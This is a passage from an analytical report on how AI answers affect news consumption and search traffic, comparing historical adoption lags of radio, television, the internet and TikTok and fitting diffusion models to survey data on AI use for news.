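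An aggregator can take readers from publishers when a headline is enough for them, or bring publishers new readers by showing people stories they wouldn't have found. The second effect seems to have been larger when the extract was a sentence or two. An AI Overview shows much more of the content, and Agarwal and Sen found that the links inside overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. They also argue that a publisher can't recover its visits by opting out, because Google can still write an overview from other sources. The aggregator studies are therefore a poor guide to AI answers on factual questions, though perhaps a better one for subjects where people want the full account.

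### What people learn and how they follow the news

None of the studies of AI Overviews tested what people knew afterwards. A lost click may come from someone who learned as much from an accurate overview as they would have from a website, or from someone who came away with a false belief after reading a wrong one. Satisfaction ratings can't separate these cases either, because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Researchers could again hide overviews at random, then question people about the subjects they had searched for.

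The results also may not apply to news. Agarwal and Sen sorted searches by purpose, not subject, and an encyclopedia is a poor proxy for a newspaper. If each overview cut clicks by 39.8%, political searches would lose about 3% of their clicks and health searches about 11%, given how often Xu and colleagues found overviews in trending searches on those subjects. Each overview could reduce clicks less for news if readers want a reporter's full account, or more if they only want a fact such as who won.

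*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) studies news directly, but only AI search within one publisher's archive. Readers read fewer articles per search but searched more, so each read slightly more articles in total. The publisher benefited because the extra searches took place on its own site. When AI answers lead people to search more on Google, the extra searches take place on Google's site, and a single answer may draw on several publishers without sending a reader to any of them.

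## How quickly earlier media became main sources of news

Radio and television each became the news source Americans named most often, but only years after most homes had a set. The internet still trailed television in 2013, about twelve years after half of Americans were online. These histories give some idea of how long after most people start using AI they might come to rely on it for news.

Three dates matter for each medium: when half the population had it, when half used it for news, and when more people named it as their main source of news than any other. The dates below are approximate because polls were often years apart.

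| Medium | Half had it | Half used it for news | Most-named main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, US | Early 1930s | By 1945 | By 1945, but not in 1947 |
| Television, US | About 1954 | Between 1957 and 1970, on a given day | 1963, or a few years later |
| Internet, US | About 2001 | Not by 2004, on three or more days a week | Not by 2013 |
| Social and video networks, 48 markets | No comparable figure | By 2021 | By 2026, among younger adults |
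| TikTok, US | No comparable figure | Not by 2026 | Not by 2026 |

### Radio's wartime lead

The Census Bureau counted a radio in about 40% of American homes in 1930 and 83% in 1940, so ownership passed half early in the 1930s. *Radio Listening in America* (Lazarsfeld and Kendall, 1948) reports two polls that asked listeners whether they got most of their daily news from newspapers or the radio. In the fall of 1945, 61% said radio and 35% said newspapers. Two years later, newspapers led by 48% to 44%.

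Lazarsfeld and Kendall attribute the reversal to the end of the war. During the war, people wanted news immediately, and radio was faster than any newspaper. In the 1947 sample, 91% had a radio in working order, so radio's loss of its lead can't be explained by people giving up their sets. A medium can therefore become the main source of news because of current events, and lose that position when events change.

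Radio was already ahead in the 1945 poll, the earlier of only two, so it may have taken the lead before then. The lag from majority ownership was at most about thirteen years and may have been much shorter.

### Television and the Roper polls

Television spread faster than radio had. The Census Bureau found televisions in about 12% of homes in 1950 and 87% in 1960, and ownership passed 50% around 1954. The usual evidence for when television became the main source of news is a series of polls by Elmo Roper's research firm, which asked people where they "usually get most of your news about what's going on in the world today". People could give more than one answer. *Electronic Media* (Sterling, 1984), a collection of broadcasting statistics, gives the results.

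| Year | Television | Newspapers | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 51% | 57% | 34% |
| 1961 | 52% | 57% | 34% |
| 1963 | 55% | 53% | 29% |
| 1964 | 58% | 56% | 26% |
| 1967 | 64% | 55% | 28% |
| 1972 | 64% | 50% | 21% |
| 1982 | 65% | 44% | 18% |

Television overtook newspapers as the main source of news between 1961 and 1963, about nine years after half of homes had a set. But its lead was only two points in both 1963 and 1964, which could be sampling error. The nine-point lead in 1967 is much stronger evidence that television had moved ahead.

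The television industry paid for these polls. Its new Television Information Office commissioned the first one during the scandal over rigged quiz shows, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1959). Roper also asked people which medium they would keep if they could have only one, and Broadcasting reports that 42% chose television and 32% newspapers. Newspapers came out ahead in 1961, when a newspaper trade group asked how people would feel if they had to get along without each medium. Broadcasting (1961) reported that 49% said they would feel "quite lost" without newspapers and 28% without television.

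Carter and Greenberg (1965) suspected that letting people give several answers to Roper's question favored television. For *Newspapers or Television*, they telephoned more than 500 adults around San Jose, California, and asked half of them the original question and the other half a version that allowed only one answer.

| | One answer allowed | Several answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 44% | 79% |
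| Television | 32% | 66% |
| Radio | 14% | 53% |

Newspapers led television by 12 percentage points in one version of the question and 13 in the other. Carter and Greenberg saw a bias because allowing several answers raised television's figure by 106% and newspapers' by only 80%, but both figures rose by about the same number of percentage points.

If the proportional increases applied to the whole country, Roper's 1963 figures would correspond to about 30% for newspapers and 27% for television in a poll that allowed one answer, and television would have caught up in about 1967. This correction is probably too large, because people in San Jose gave many more answers each than Roper's national sample did. Television probably overtook newspapers between 1963 and 1967, nine to thirteen years after half of homes had a television.

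Newspapers kept their lead in daily reach for much longer. Sterling also gives polls for newspaper publishers that asked what people had used the day before. In 1957, 71% had read a newspaper and 38% had watched television news. By 1977, television had risen to 62%, but newspapers were still at 69%. For at least ten years, more Americans read a newspaper than watched television news on a given day, yet more named television than newspapers as a source of most of their news. This could happen if people got most of what they knew from the evening broadcast and also looked at the paper.

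### Some subjects moved much earlier than others

Television became the leading source on national elections before half of American homes had a set. In a 1952 survey of more than 1,700 voting-age citizens, cited by Sterling, 31% named television as their main source on the campaign, 27% named radio and 22% named newspapers. The University of Texas's *Public's Sources of Political Information during Election Campaigns* dates television's dominance in election coverage to the end of the 1950s, which is later but still before television became the leading source of news in general.

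In 1964, people named television far more often than newspapers for national elections (64% to 36%), but newspapers more often for local ones (42% to 27%). Television first led for local elections in 1980, and newspapers led again by two points in 1982.

The likely reason is what each medium covered. National networks broadcast conventions and presidential candidates to everyone, while few stations had time for a race for county treasurer. The crossings for national and local elections were three decades apart, much longer than the gap between owning a television and relying on it for news in general. Giving a single date for when a medium "took over" hides most of this variation.

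### Online news

Internet use in the US rose from about 20% of people in 1997 to 60% in 2002, and probably passed half in about 2001. The 1997 and 2002 figures come from the International Telecommunication Union, and *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares them with AI adoption.

Regular use of the internet for news grew quickly at first and then slowed. Pew Research Center surveys found that 2% of Americans got news online at least three days a week in 1995, 13% in 1998 and 23% in 2000. The share then rose only to 25% in 2002 and 29% in 2004. In its 2002 report, Pew linked the slowdown to slower growth in internet access. If that is right, much of the earlier growth came from people who had just gained internet access, and less from existing users changing their habits.

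In June 2013, 55% of Americans named television as their main source of news, 21% the internet, 9% newspapers or other print and 6% radio, according to Gallup's *TV Is Americans' Main Source of News*. Gallup let people answer in their own words, so someone who read a newspaper's website could have said either "the internet" or the newspaper's name. The internet had passed print by then but was 34 points behind television.

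### How social media came to lead in 2026

In 2026, social and video networks became the most widely used source of news for the first time across the 48 markets in the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). A comparison with 2021 figures in Press Gazette shows that the share of people using them for news had not grown since then.

| Weekly use for news | 2021 | 2026 |
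|---|---|---|
| Social and video networks | 56% | 54% |
| Television | 64% | 52% |
| News websites and apps | 63% | 51% |

The Reuters Institute calls this "more of a drift" than a shift. Social and video networks gained three points in the last year, which may be partly because Meta said in 2025 that it would show more news on Facebook. Over the five years, though, they overtook television and news sites because those sources each lost twelve points.

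Many of those who left did not move to another source. Since 2021, the share of people who are very or extremely interested in news has fallen by 13 points. The share who typically follow news only once a week and have little or no interest in it rose from 16% to 25%. A source can therefore reach first place by keeping its audience while others lose theirs, and a forecast based only on the growth of the new medium would miss this.

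The share of people who call social and video networks their main source of news grew from 22% to 30%. Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% now name social media, video networks or AI chatbots, 32 percentage points more than the next source. People aged 45 and over still name television most often. Social and video networks have also overtaken older media at very different times in different countries. In Indonesia, 48% of people call these networks their main source, compared with 18% in Germany.

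### TikTok

TikTok has the best year-by-year data of any recent news source. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports the share of US adults who regularly get news there.

| Age group | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 3% | 10% | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| 18–29 | 9% | 26% | 39% | 43% | 39% |
| 30–49 | 2% | 10% | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| 50–64 | 1% | 4% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
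| 65 and over | under 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The figure for all adults rose by three or four points every year until 2025 and then stopped rising. Extending that trend in 2025 would have given 23% or 24% for 2026. The fall among people under 30 could be due to chance, but their figure is no higher now than it was two years ago.

After five years of rapid growth on TikTok, fewer than half of the people in every age group regularly get news there. The overall average depends heavily on the young. By 2021, 18% of people under 30 regularly got news on TikTok. People aged 30 to 49 reached that level about three years later, and people over 50 are still far below it.

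### Has AI spread faster than the internet or smartphones?

Bick and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 working-age Americans in August and November 2024, with questions modeled on the ones the Census Bureau has asked about computers since 1984. They counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product and found that 39.6% of people used generative AI after two years, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three.

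The later journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the late-2024 figure to 45%. Quarterly data in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) show that the share had passed half by spring 2025 and reached 61.8% a year later. The six-country surveys by Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher of the Reuters Institute used a stricter measure and also found rapid adoption, with 51% using a standalone AI tool every week less than four years after ChatGPT's launch.

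Neither group asked comparable questions about smartphones. About half of American adults had a smartphone by 2013, six years after the first iPhone, so generative AI reached that share in less than half the time. But buying a phone and signing a contract is a much bigger step than opening a free website.

The comparison also depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues used 1981 for the IBM PC, 1995 for the opening of the internet to commercial traffic and 2022 for ChatGPT, dates they chose partly by asking ChatGPT. They note that three popular home computers were already on sale in 1977, which would make computers look slower still. An earlier starting date would make AI look slower too, but no reasonable date would erase its lead over the internet. If internet use grew evenly between 1997 and 2002, it reached 45% about five years after 1995. To cancel the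 lead, AI's starting date would have to move back three years, to late 2019, when hardly anyone outside the field had used a generative AI product.

Comparing the later pace of adoption doesn't require choosing a starting date. Between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2026, generative AI use rose by 17 percentage points, nearly 10 points a year. Internet use rose by an average of 8 points a year as it went from 20% to 60%. The internet figures cover people of all ages, while the AI figures cover only those aged 18 to 64, so the real difference in pace may be smaller. Most of AI's lead over the internet comes from its first two years.

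Cost explains much of that early lead. Generative AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, and the main products have free versions, whereas a personal computer was expensive and the internet required a modem and a subscription. Bick and colleagues make this point, and their figures support it. At work, where the employer usually pays, 27% of workers used AI after two years and 25% used computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. In the journal version, AI was also ahead at work, but by less than overall.

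Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) claims that AI spread about twice as fast as television. It compares the share of people who used an AI tool in the past month with the share who owned a television. It says television ownership reached 65% in late 1950, which can't be right if the April 1950 census found a set in only 12% of homes. Verasight's survey helps explain why AI spread quickly, since only 3% of non-users cited expense as a reason for not using it.

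TikTok would be a fairer comparison because it is also a free service on devices people already had. Pew asks whether people "regularly" get news from TikTok but whether they get it at least "sometimes" from chatbots, so we can't tell which has grown faster as a source of news by comparing the 20% for TikTok with the 15% that Haner reports for chatbots. Both figures are far below half. How quickly people adopt generative AI for any purpose is weak evidence of how soon they will depend on it for news.

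### Replacement or addition

People took up radio while continuing to read newspapers. In 1947, about nine in ten Americans had a working radio and nine in ten usually read a daily newspaper. Lazarsfeld and Kendall found that people who used one medium heavily tended to use others heavily too. They thought this was because someone interested in a subject looks for it everywhere, while someone with little free time uses every medium less. They warned that television might change this pattern, but at first newspapers kept most of their readers, and their daily reach hardly fell between 1957 and 1977.

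Recent evidence also suggests that people add new sources of news to older ones. The Reuters Institute found that people who get news from online creators use more traditional media than the average person, and only 3% of people rely on creators alone. Similarly, 54% of people get news from social or video networks, and including people who get news from chatbots raises the total only to 56%. Since 10% of people use chatbots for news, about eight in ten of those chatbot users must also get news from social or video networks.

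There is also evidence that newer media replaced older ones. Radio's share in the Roper polls fell from 34% to 18% between 1959 and 1982. The share of Americans who regularly watched a network's evening news fell from 42% in 1996 to 30% in 2000, as online news grew. Pew Research Center's *Internet Sapping Broadcast News Audience* associates this decline with the internet, but cable television is another possible cause. Pew's *Internet News Takes Off* reported that watching cable news had become as common as watching network news, and that the share of people who watched only network and local news had halved since 1993.

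Newspapers at first seemed to gain readers from the internet, as the title of Pew Research Center's *Online Papers Modestly Boost Newspaper Readership* (2006) suggests. Whether online reading added to newspaper reading or replaced it depends on whether "newspaper" includes the paper's website. Someone who switches from the printed paper to its website still reads articles by the same reporters, whereas someone who switches to AI answers based on those articles no longer reads the articles themselves.

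The two kinds of evidence are consistent if people add new sources first and drop old ones later. A survey taken in a medium's first few years would then tend to find people adding it to their older sources, even if it later replaced them. Much of the decline in older sources may come from young people who never start using them. Among people aged 18 to 24 who hadn't read a newspaper in the past week, 56% told the Reuters Institute that they had never read one regularly. The share of people who get news only from social and video networks also rose from 6% in 2020 to 12% in 2026.

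### How long the lag might be

Television took nine to thirteen years to go from majority ownership to leading as a main source of news, and it is the only one of these media with usable dates for both. Radio took no more than about thirteen years, and the internet still trailed television after twelve. These cases suggest that people usually come to rely on a medium for news a decade or more after most of them have it, though radio could have been quicker.

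The share of working-age Americans using generative AI passed half in 2025, so a lag like television's would make it the most-named source of news in the middle or late 2030s. Use for news is still far behind general use. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of US adults used chatbots for news in February 2026, when about 58% of working-age adults used generative AI for something. The lag could be shorter for AI, because a search company can show AI answers to people who never chose to use them. But AI might also never become the most-named source. TikTok's growth as a news source, for example, stopped at 20% of adults.

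There are too few cases to choose between these possibilities, and they aren't independent, because each new medium competed with the ones before it. Nearly all the dates come from the United States, and the list is biased towards media that succeeded. Lazarsfeld and Kendall cite a 1948 article on the new media that might challenge radio, whose title names television, FM and facsimile, a way of sending printed pages into homes over the air. Facsimile newspapers never found a mass audience, so they don't appear in histories of how long a new medium takes to become a main source of news.

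## Trend models and forecasts

In the six-country surveys, the share of adults who used AI to get news in the past week rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. Extending these figures to 2030 gives 12%, 21% or 81%, depending on the curve used. Three data points are too few to show which curve is right, so a forecaster also needs evidence about how AI answers reach people.

### Five ways to extend a trend

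A straight line adds the same number of percentage points in every period. If *y* is the share of people using AI, *y*₀ its starting level, *d* the increase per period and *t* the number of periods:

*y*(*t*) = *y*₀ + *dt*

The line has no ceiling and eventually passes 100%, so it can only be an approximation for a limited time.

Constant growth multiplies the share by the same factor *g* in every period:

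*y*(*t*) = *y*₀*g*ᵗ

This assumes that each user brings in the same number of new users however many people have already joined. That assumption can hold only while plenty of non-users remain.

The logistic curve starts out like constant growth and then levels off at a ceiling, *K*:

*y*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *C* exp(−*rt*))

Here *r* is the early growth rate and *C* sets the starting level. *y* grows at the rate *ry*(1 − *y*/*K*). The term in brackets is close to 1 when few people have adopted and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Growth in percentage points is fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point. The model assumes that people take up a product by copying its users, and that growth slows in proportion to the share of the potential audience that has joined.

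The Bass model, from 1969, adds people who adopt without copying anyone. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, use it to forecast sales of electric cars in Germany. If *F* is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, it grows at the rate:

(*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

The coefficient *p* covers adoption through influences other than imitation, such as advertising or a person's own curiosity, and *q* covers imitation. Multiplying *F* by the ceiling gives the share of the population that has adopted. When *p* is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) found a *p* consistent with zero for home solar panels, so both models described the growth equally well.

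The Fisher-Pry model, from 1971, describes a new technology taking over a market from an old one. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) lists it alongside the logistic and Bass models as one of the classic S-curves. If *s* is the new technology's share:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *Cg*ᵗ

The ratio of new technology to old grows by a constant factor each period. The new technology's share therefore follows a logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100%, which assumes that it eventually replaces the old technology completely.

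That assumption fits AI's share of all information occasions better than it fits reach, because someone can use a chatbot and a newspaper in the same week. It may be too strong even for occasions. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, found that chatbots had partly replaced web search for 34% of respondents and completely replaced it for 5%. These percentages probably describe only people who had noticed some change in their habits, since just 35% of all chatbot users reported a definite shift. Complete replacement was therefore rare, even though 80% of the sample used chatbots.

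### From 12% to 81% with the same three figures

If *a*, *b* and *c* are three values equally spaced in time, the ceiling of the logistic curve through them is:

*K* = [2*abc* − *b*²(*a* + *c*)] / (*ac* − *b*²)

For 3%, 6% and 9%, the formula gives a ceiling of 12%. It works because, on a logistic curve, the ratio of the room left below the ceiling to the level already reached shrinks by the same factor in every period. Here the ratio falls by a factor of three each time, from 9/3 to 6/6 to 3/9.

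The table uses four of the models to extend the news series. The first two forecast columns treat the surveys as a year apart, while the last uses the actual 29 months between the first and third surveys.

| Model | 2027 | 2030 | 2030, actual survey dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Straight line | 12% | 21% | 19% |
| Fisher-Pry | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Constant growth | 16% | 81% | 55% |

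The constant-growth curve uses the average growth over both intervals, in which the share tripled. It and the Fisher-Pry curve both miss the 2025 figure by about a point, which is well within the surveys' margin of error.

The 12% ceiling reflects the formula's arithmetic more than people's appetite for AI news. Any three values that rise in equal steps give a ceiling of twice the middle value, so 10, 20 and 30 would give 40. This happens because a logistic curve rises fastest at half its ceiling, so the formula places the middle survey at that halfway point when the rise is steady.

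The ceiling could be an artifact of rounding. Unrounded values of 3.4, 5.6 and 9.4 would also appear as 3, 6 and 9, but they grow by a slightly larger factor in the second interval than in the first, so no logistic curve with a finite ceiling passes through them. Values of 2.6, 6.4 and 8.6 would round to the same figures and give a ceiling of 9%. The published numbers are therefore compatible both with growth that has almost stopped and with growth that is not slowing.

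Rounding affects larger percentages less, but their ceilings are still unstable. The next table uses the two other series that Simon reports and shifts each figure by one point.

| Weekly use, 2024–2026 | Ceiling | Lower ceiling with one-point errors | Higher ceiling with one-point errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for information: 11, 24, 38% | 52% | 43% (from 10, 25, 37) | 89% (from 12, 23, 39) |
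| Any standalone AI tool: 18, 34, 51% | 73% | 60% (from 17, 35, 50) | 120% (from 19, 33, 52) |

A ceiling of 120% is impossible, so those figures would mean that the data show no limit below 100% of the population. Surveys of this size could well be off by one point.

### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

The early part of an S-curve shows how fast it grows but very little about where it will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem that better software can't remove. The paper describes S-curves with ceilings that differ by a factor of ten but that are identical until they approach those ceilings. Until the curves separate, a forecaster couldn't tell which one applies, even with perfect measurements.

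The Bass model has the same problem with AI news. Both curves below start from zero at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and match all three surveys to the nearest percentage point.

| | Ceiling of 15% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, outside influence per year | 0.13 | 0.022 |
| *q*, imitation per year | 0.385 | 0.07 |
| Share in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 3%, 6%, 9% | 3%, 6%, 9% |
| Share in 2030 | 14% | 20% |
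| Share in 2040 | 15% | 50% |

The two forecasts for 2030 differ by only six points, so even an annual survey would need years to separate them clearly. The choice of ceiling matters much more for 2040, when one curve has levelled off and the other has reached half the population.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Van Den Bulte and Lilien reported in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997) that estimates of the Bass ceiling often lie close to the last observation. In simulations with conditions typical of marketing, the estimate could be 20% too low. Across twelve real innovations, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%. In the solar study, for example, the fitted ceiling was only 6% above the latest number of installations. That market may have been close to saturation, but a closely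 fitting curve isn't good evidence of it.

Another study of home solar panels, *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), tested the Bass model on data not used to fit it. The Bass forecasts were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of how households weigh buying now against waiting. The study attributes the Bass model's errors to the early stage of adoption, when the data hadn't yet formed an S-curve.

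Sandberg and his colleagues advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless resistance builds up soon after the first people adopt, in which case it may be an upper bound. This could happen with AI news, because its users follow the news more closely than average. If it appeals mostly to people who already want a lot of news, growth could slow sharply once they have joined. In one of the paper's simulations, where a tenth of the population responds differently from the rest, two epidemics with very different outcomes look the same for 18 days.

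New abilities could also raise the ceiling. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve underestimates technologies that arrive in waves, and adds together three curves for successive kinds of AI in business. This avoids relying on one fixed ceiling, but the forecaster must assume a ceiling for each curve. Facebook's guide to its forecasting software, *Forecasting Growth*, likewise tells users to enter the ceiling themselves and allows it to rise over time.

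The best remedy is outside information. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* suggests borrowing the parameters of a similar product. Maier and Scherer use such comparisons to set a range of starting assumptions, which they update as sales figures arrive. A forecast for AI news then depends on which product is chosen for comparison. The share of US adults who regularly get news from TikTok stopped growing at 20%, while 64% named television as a main source of news by 1967.

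In Sandberg's test of outside information, estimates of a ceiling whose true value was 1 averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Both averages are probably closer to 1 than they would otherwise be, because the researchers allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centered on the correct answer.

The straight line has done well at forecasting one survey ahead. Someone who had only the 2024 and 2025 figures could have made these forecasts for 2026.

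| Weekly use | Straight line | Constant growth | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for news | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| AI for information | 37% | 52% | 38% |
| Any standalone AI tool | 50% | 64% | 51% |

The straight line was never more than a point off. But the same people answered all three questions, so this is closer to one test than three. A straight line also worked for TikTok until 2025, then failed when growth stopped.

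### What default settings do to a trend

The logistic and Bass models describe people who decide one at a time to adopt something. A search engine can put AI answers in front of all its users in a day, including those who would never have chosen them. To reproduce this in the Bass model, *p* would have to jump from a few percent a year to nearly 100 percent in one day, then fall back. No curve fitted to the earlier data could predict the date or size of such a jump.

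A company's decision about where to launch a product can greatly affect how many people see AI answers. While AI Overviews were unavailable in France in 2025, people there were only about half as likely as people in the other five countries to report seeing AI answers in search. A launch could close most of this gap in weeks, but a forecaster who attributed the gap to French attitudes would have expected it to close gradually.

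One AI feature can also bring people to another. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). When a company changes how people reach a product in this way, earlier usage is a poor guide to later usage.

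The reach of search answers depends on how many searches people make and how often the search engine adds an answer. If someone makes *n* searches on a subject in a week and each has a probability *r* of producing an AI answer, the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 7.5% of political searches show an AI answer, as Xu and colleagues found, a person who makes five such searches a week has a 32% chance of seeing at least one. If Google showed AI answers on political searches as often as on health searches, 26.6% of the time, the chance would be 79%. Both figures assume that the five searches are independent, so they are too high if some people search only for politicians' names. Still, a change in one company's policy could more than double the share of people who see an AI answer each week, even if nobody changed their search habits.

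Changing a default can reduce reach just as quickly, as when a company withdraws AI answers from a subject after a serious error or a court order. The logistic and Bass curves never fall, so they cannot represent such a drop. A forecaster should treat these decisions as separate events and make one forecast for each outcome, because an average of the forecasts may describe a situation that never occurs.

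### A forecast by route, subject and age

For standalone chatbots, the share of AI users who ask for news can be estimated by dividing the percentage of people who use AI for news by the percentage who use it at all. This gives 17% (3/18), 18% (6/34) and 18% (9/51). The share barely changed, so almost all the growth in news use seems to have come from growth in the number of AI users. Rounding makes the 2024 share uncertain by about three points either way.

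GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the Digital News Report as finding that the use of AI for news is growing more slowly than the use of AI tools in general. That is true in percentage points, but both have roughly tripled since 2024. The use of AI for information has grown faster than either. The share of weekly AI users who use it this way rose from 61% to 75%, so those users did change what they do with AI.

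The ranges below are judgments, meant to contain the true figure about four times in five.

| Measure | 2026 | Range for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for news weekly, six countries | 9% | 9–30% |
| Use AI for information weekly, six countries | 38% | 42–81% |
| Use AI for health information monthly, US | 29% | 35–60% |
| Use chatbots for midterm election information, US | 8% | 7–28% |
| See an AI search answer on news weekly, if Google keeps its limits | Not measured | 16–32% |
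| See an AI search answer on news weekly, if Google drops its limits | Not measured | 48–72% |

The news and information ranges assume that 60% to 90% of adults will use a standalone AI tool every week, and that 15% to 33% of those users will use it for news and 70% to 90% for information. For news, middle values of 75% and 20% give a central forecast of 15% of adults, a little below the straight-line trend.

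Extending KFF's two monthly figures for health in a straight line gives about 54% in 2030. The range extends further below 54% than above it because older people, who have the most health questions, use chatbots least. The election range is based on two assumptions rather than a trend: 60% to 80% of adults will use chatbots, and 12% to 35% of those users will ask about the election, compared with 15% in October 2026.

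The search ranges are based on the assumption that 80% of people will see an AI answer each week, up from 57%. If Google keeps its limits on AI answers about news, 20% to 40% of those people would see one on a news subject. Without the limits, 60% to 90% would. The ranges don't overlap, so Google's policy on news matters more to this forecast than all the other uncertainties combined. These figures measure how many people see an AI answer, but not how often they read no further.

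A forecast by age provides a check on the totals. In the Reuters Institute's 48-market survey, 17% of the youngest group and 5% of the oldest used chatbots for news weekly. If nobody changed their habits, young adults would replace the oldest ones, about one adult in fifteen over four years, and the share of all adults using chatbots this way would rise by less than one percentage point. Nearly all growth by 2030 must therefore come from current adults changing their habits.

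Older people show some sign of this. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes an audience for AI search that is getting older. If every age group used chatbots for news each week at the rate today's youngest do, the total would be 17%. Reaching 30% would also require much heavier use among the young. If they stayed 1.7 times as likely as the average adult to use chatbots for news, about half of them would have to do so every week. This is possible, but TikTok never reached that level among Americans under 30.

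### How published forecasts have done

The best-known forecast in this field appears to have been wrong. In February 2024, the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. In October 2026, Pichai said Google queries were growing at their fastest yearly pace in five years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*). Google doesn't publish the number of searches, so outsiders can't check his claim, but a fall of around 25% would be hard to reconcile with it.

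Gartner's forecast for "traditional" searches would not be correct even if AI Mode searches were excluded. There is some case for excluding them, because Google now handles many conversational questions itself, and Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones. But AI Mode accounts for only 6.8% of searches, so Google's total would still have had to fall by about 20% for traditional searches to fall by 25%. The forecast could come true only if every search that brings up an AI Overview stopped counting as traditional, and Gartner was predicting that people would leave search engines, not that search engines would change.

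Gartner seems to have wrongly assumed that people who start using AI tools stop using search engines. Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, reports Similarweb's finding that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. Other research finds that people make fewer searches, which is consistent with this if they keep using Google but less often. Total searches can still rise if new kinds of questions replace the lost ones. By January 2026, Gartner (2026) itself described generative AI tools as "far from replacing traditional channels".

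The trade publication Search Engine Land called the forecast "just a guess" when it appeared. Gartner (2025) made a similar prediction that AI assistants would reduce mobile app use by 25% by 2027, which is still open. Both forecasts use the same round number and assume that people will replace one tool with another.

News executives seem to have made the opposite mistake and expected too small a change. For the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), 268 media leaders estimated how their search traffic would change over three years. On average, they expected a 43% fall, but about a fifth expected to lose more than 75% and a few expected to lose less than 20%. The institute chose the leaders for their positions, so they don't represent all publishers.

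A fall of 43% over three years is about 17% a year, half the 33% that publishers had lost in the year before the forecast. In September 2026, Southern (2026) reported an even faster fall of 40% in a year in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*. If publishers lost 40% in the first year of the forecast, they could lose only another 5% of what remained over the next two years for the forecast to be right. Some of the 40% probably came before the forecast period began, and the two reports may cover different sites, but the forecast fall already looks too small.

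In December 2025, Simon correctly predicted that the use of AI as an information gateway would "only rise further" in 2026, and weekly use for information then rose from 24% to 38%. This was an easy forecast because weekly use had more than doubled shortly before he made it. Every model in this section would have predicted a rise, except a logistic curve that had already reached its ceiling. The forecast also gave no number, so an increase of one point would have made it correct.

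A vague forecast can be impossible to score. According to the journalism site iMEdD Lab, the Reuters Institute asked 17 experts about 2026, and one of the five themes in their answers was that AI systems were "becoming a primary gateway to news". Only 1% of people name AI as their main source, so it isn't the primary gateway in that sense. But the experts could say that the change is still under way, because "becoming" sets no date or threshold.

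Forecasts can also fail by assuming growth that is too slow. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* predicts that more than half of US internet users will use generative AI by 2027 and almost 60% by 2030. Bick and colleagues had already measured 61.8% among working-age Americans in spring 2026. EMARKETER's population includes older people, who use AI less, but its forecast still assumes only a few points of growth in three years.

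A forecasting platform or expert panel could, for example, ask what share of adults in the six countries will say in the 2027 survey that they used AI to get information in the past week. The answer would help distinguish the models, because the logistic curve gives 46%, the straight line 52%, Fisher-Pry 58% and constant growth 71%. A question about using AI for news would be less useful, because the logistic curve and the line are only about one point apart for 2027. The question should name the survey and its exact wording.

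### What could bend the trend

An accuracy scandal would probably reduce trust more than use. In a survey of 377 US consumers, Gartner (2025) found that 53% distrusted AI search results or lacked confidence in them, and 41% said AI summaries made searching more frustrating. Use of AI for information kept growing anyway. A scandal would have a larger effect if it led a search company to turn off AI answers for a subject.

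Caution could still limit AI use where mistakes have serious consequences. Taylor (2026), in *Why Users Are Fleeing To AI-Free Search*, reports that 57% of people prefer traditional search for important topics. Taylor also reports that about 82% haven't used generative AI regularly, which is hard to reconcile with weekly use of 51% in the six countries. The 57% may therefore come from an unusually cautious group or an earlier period.

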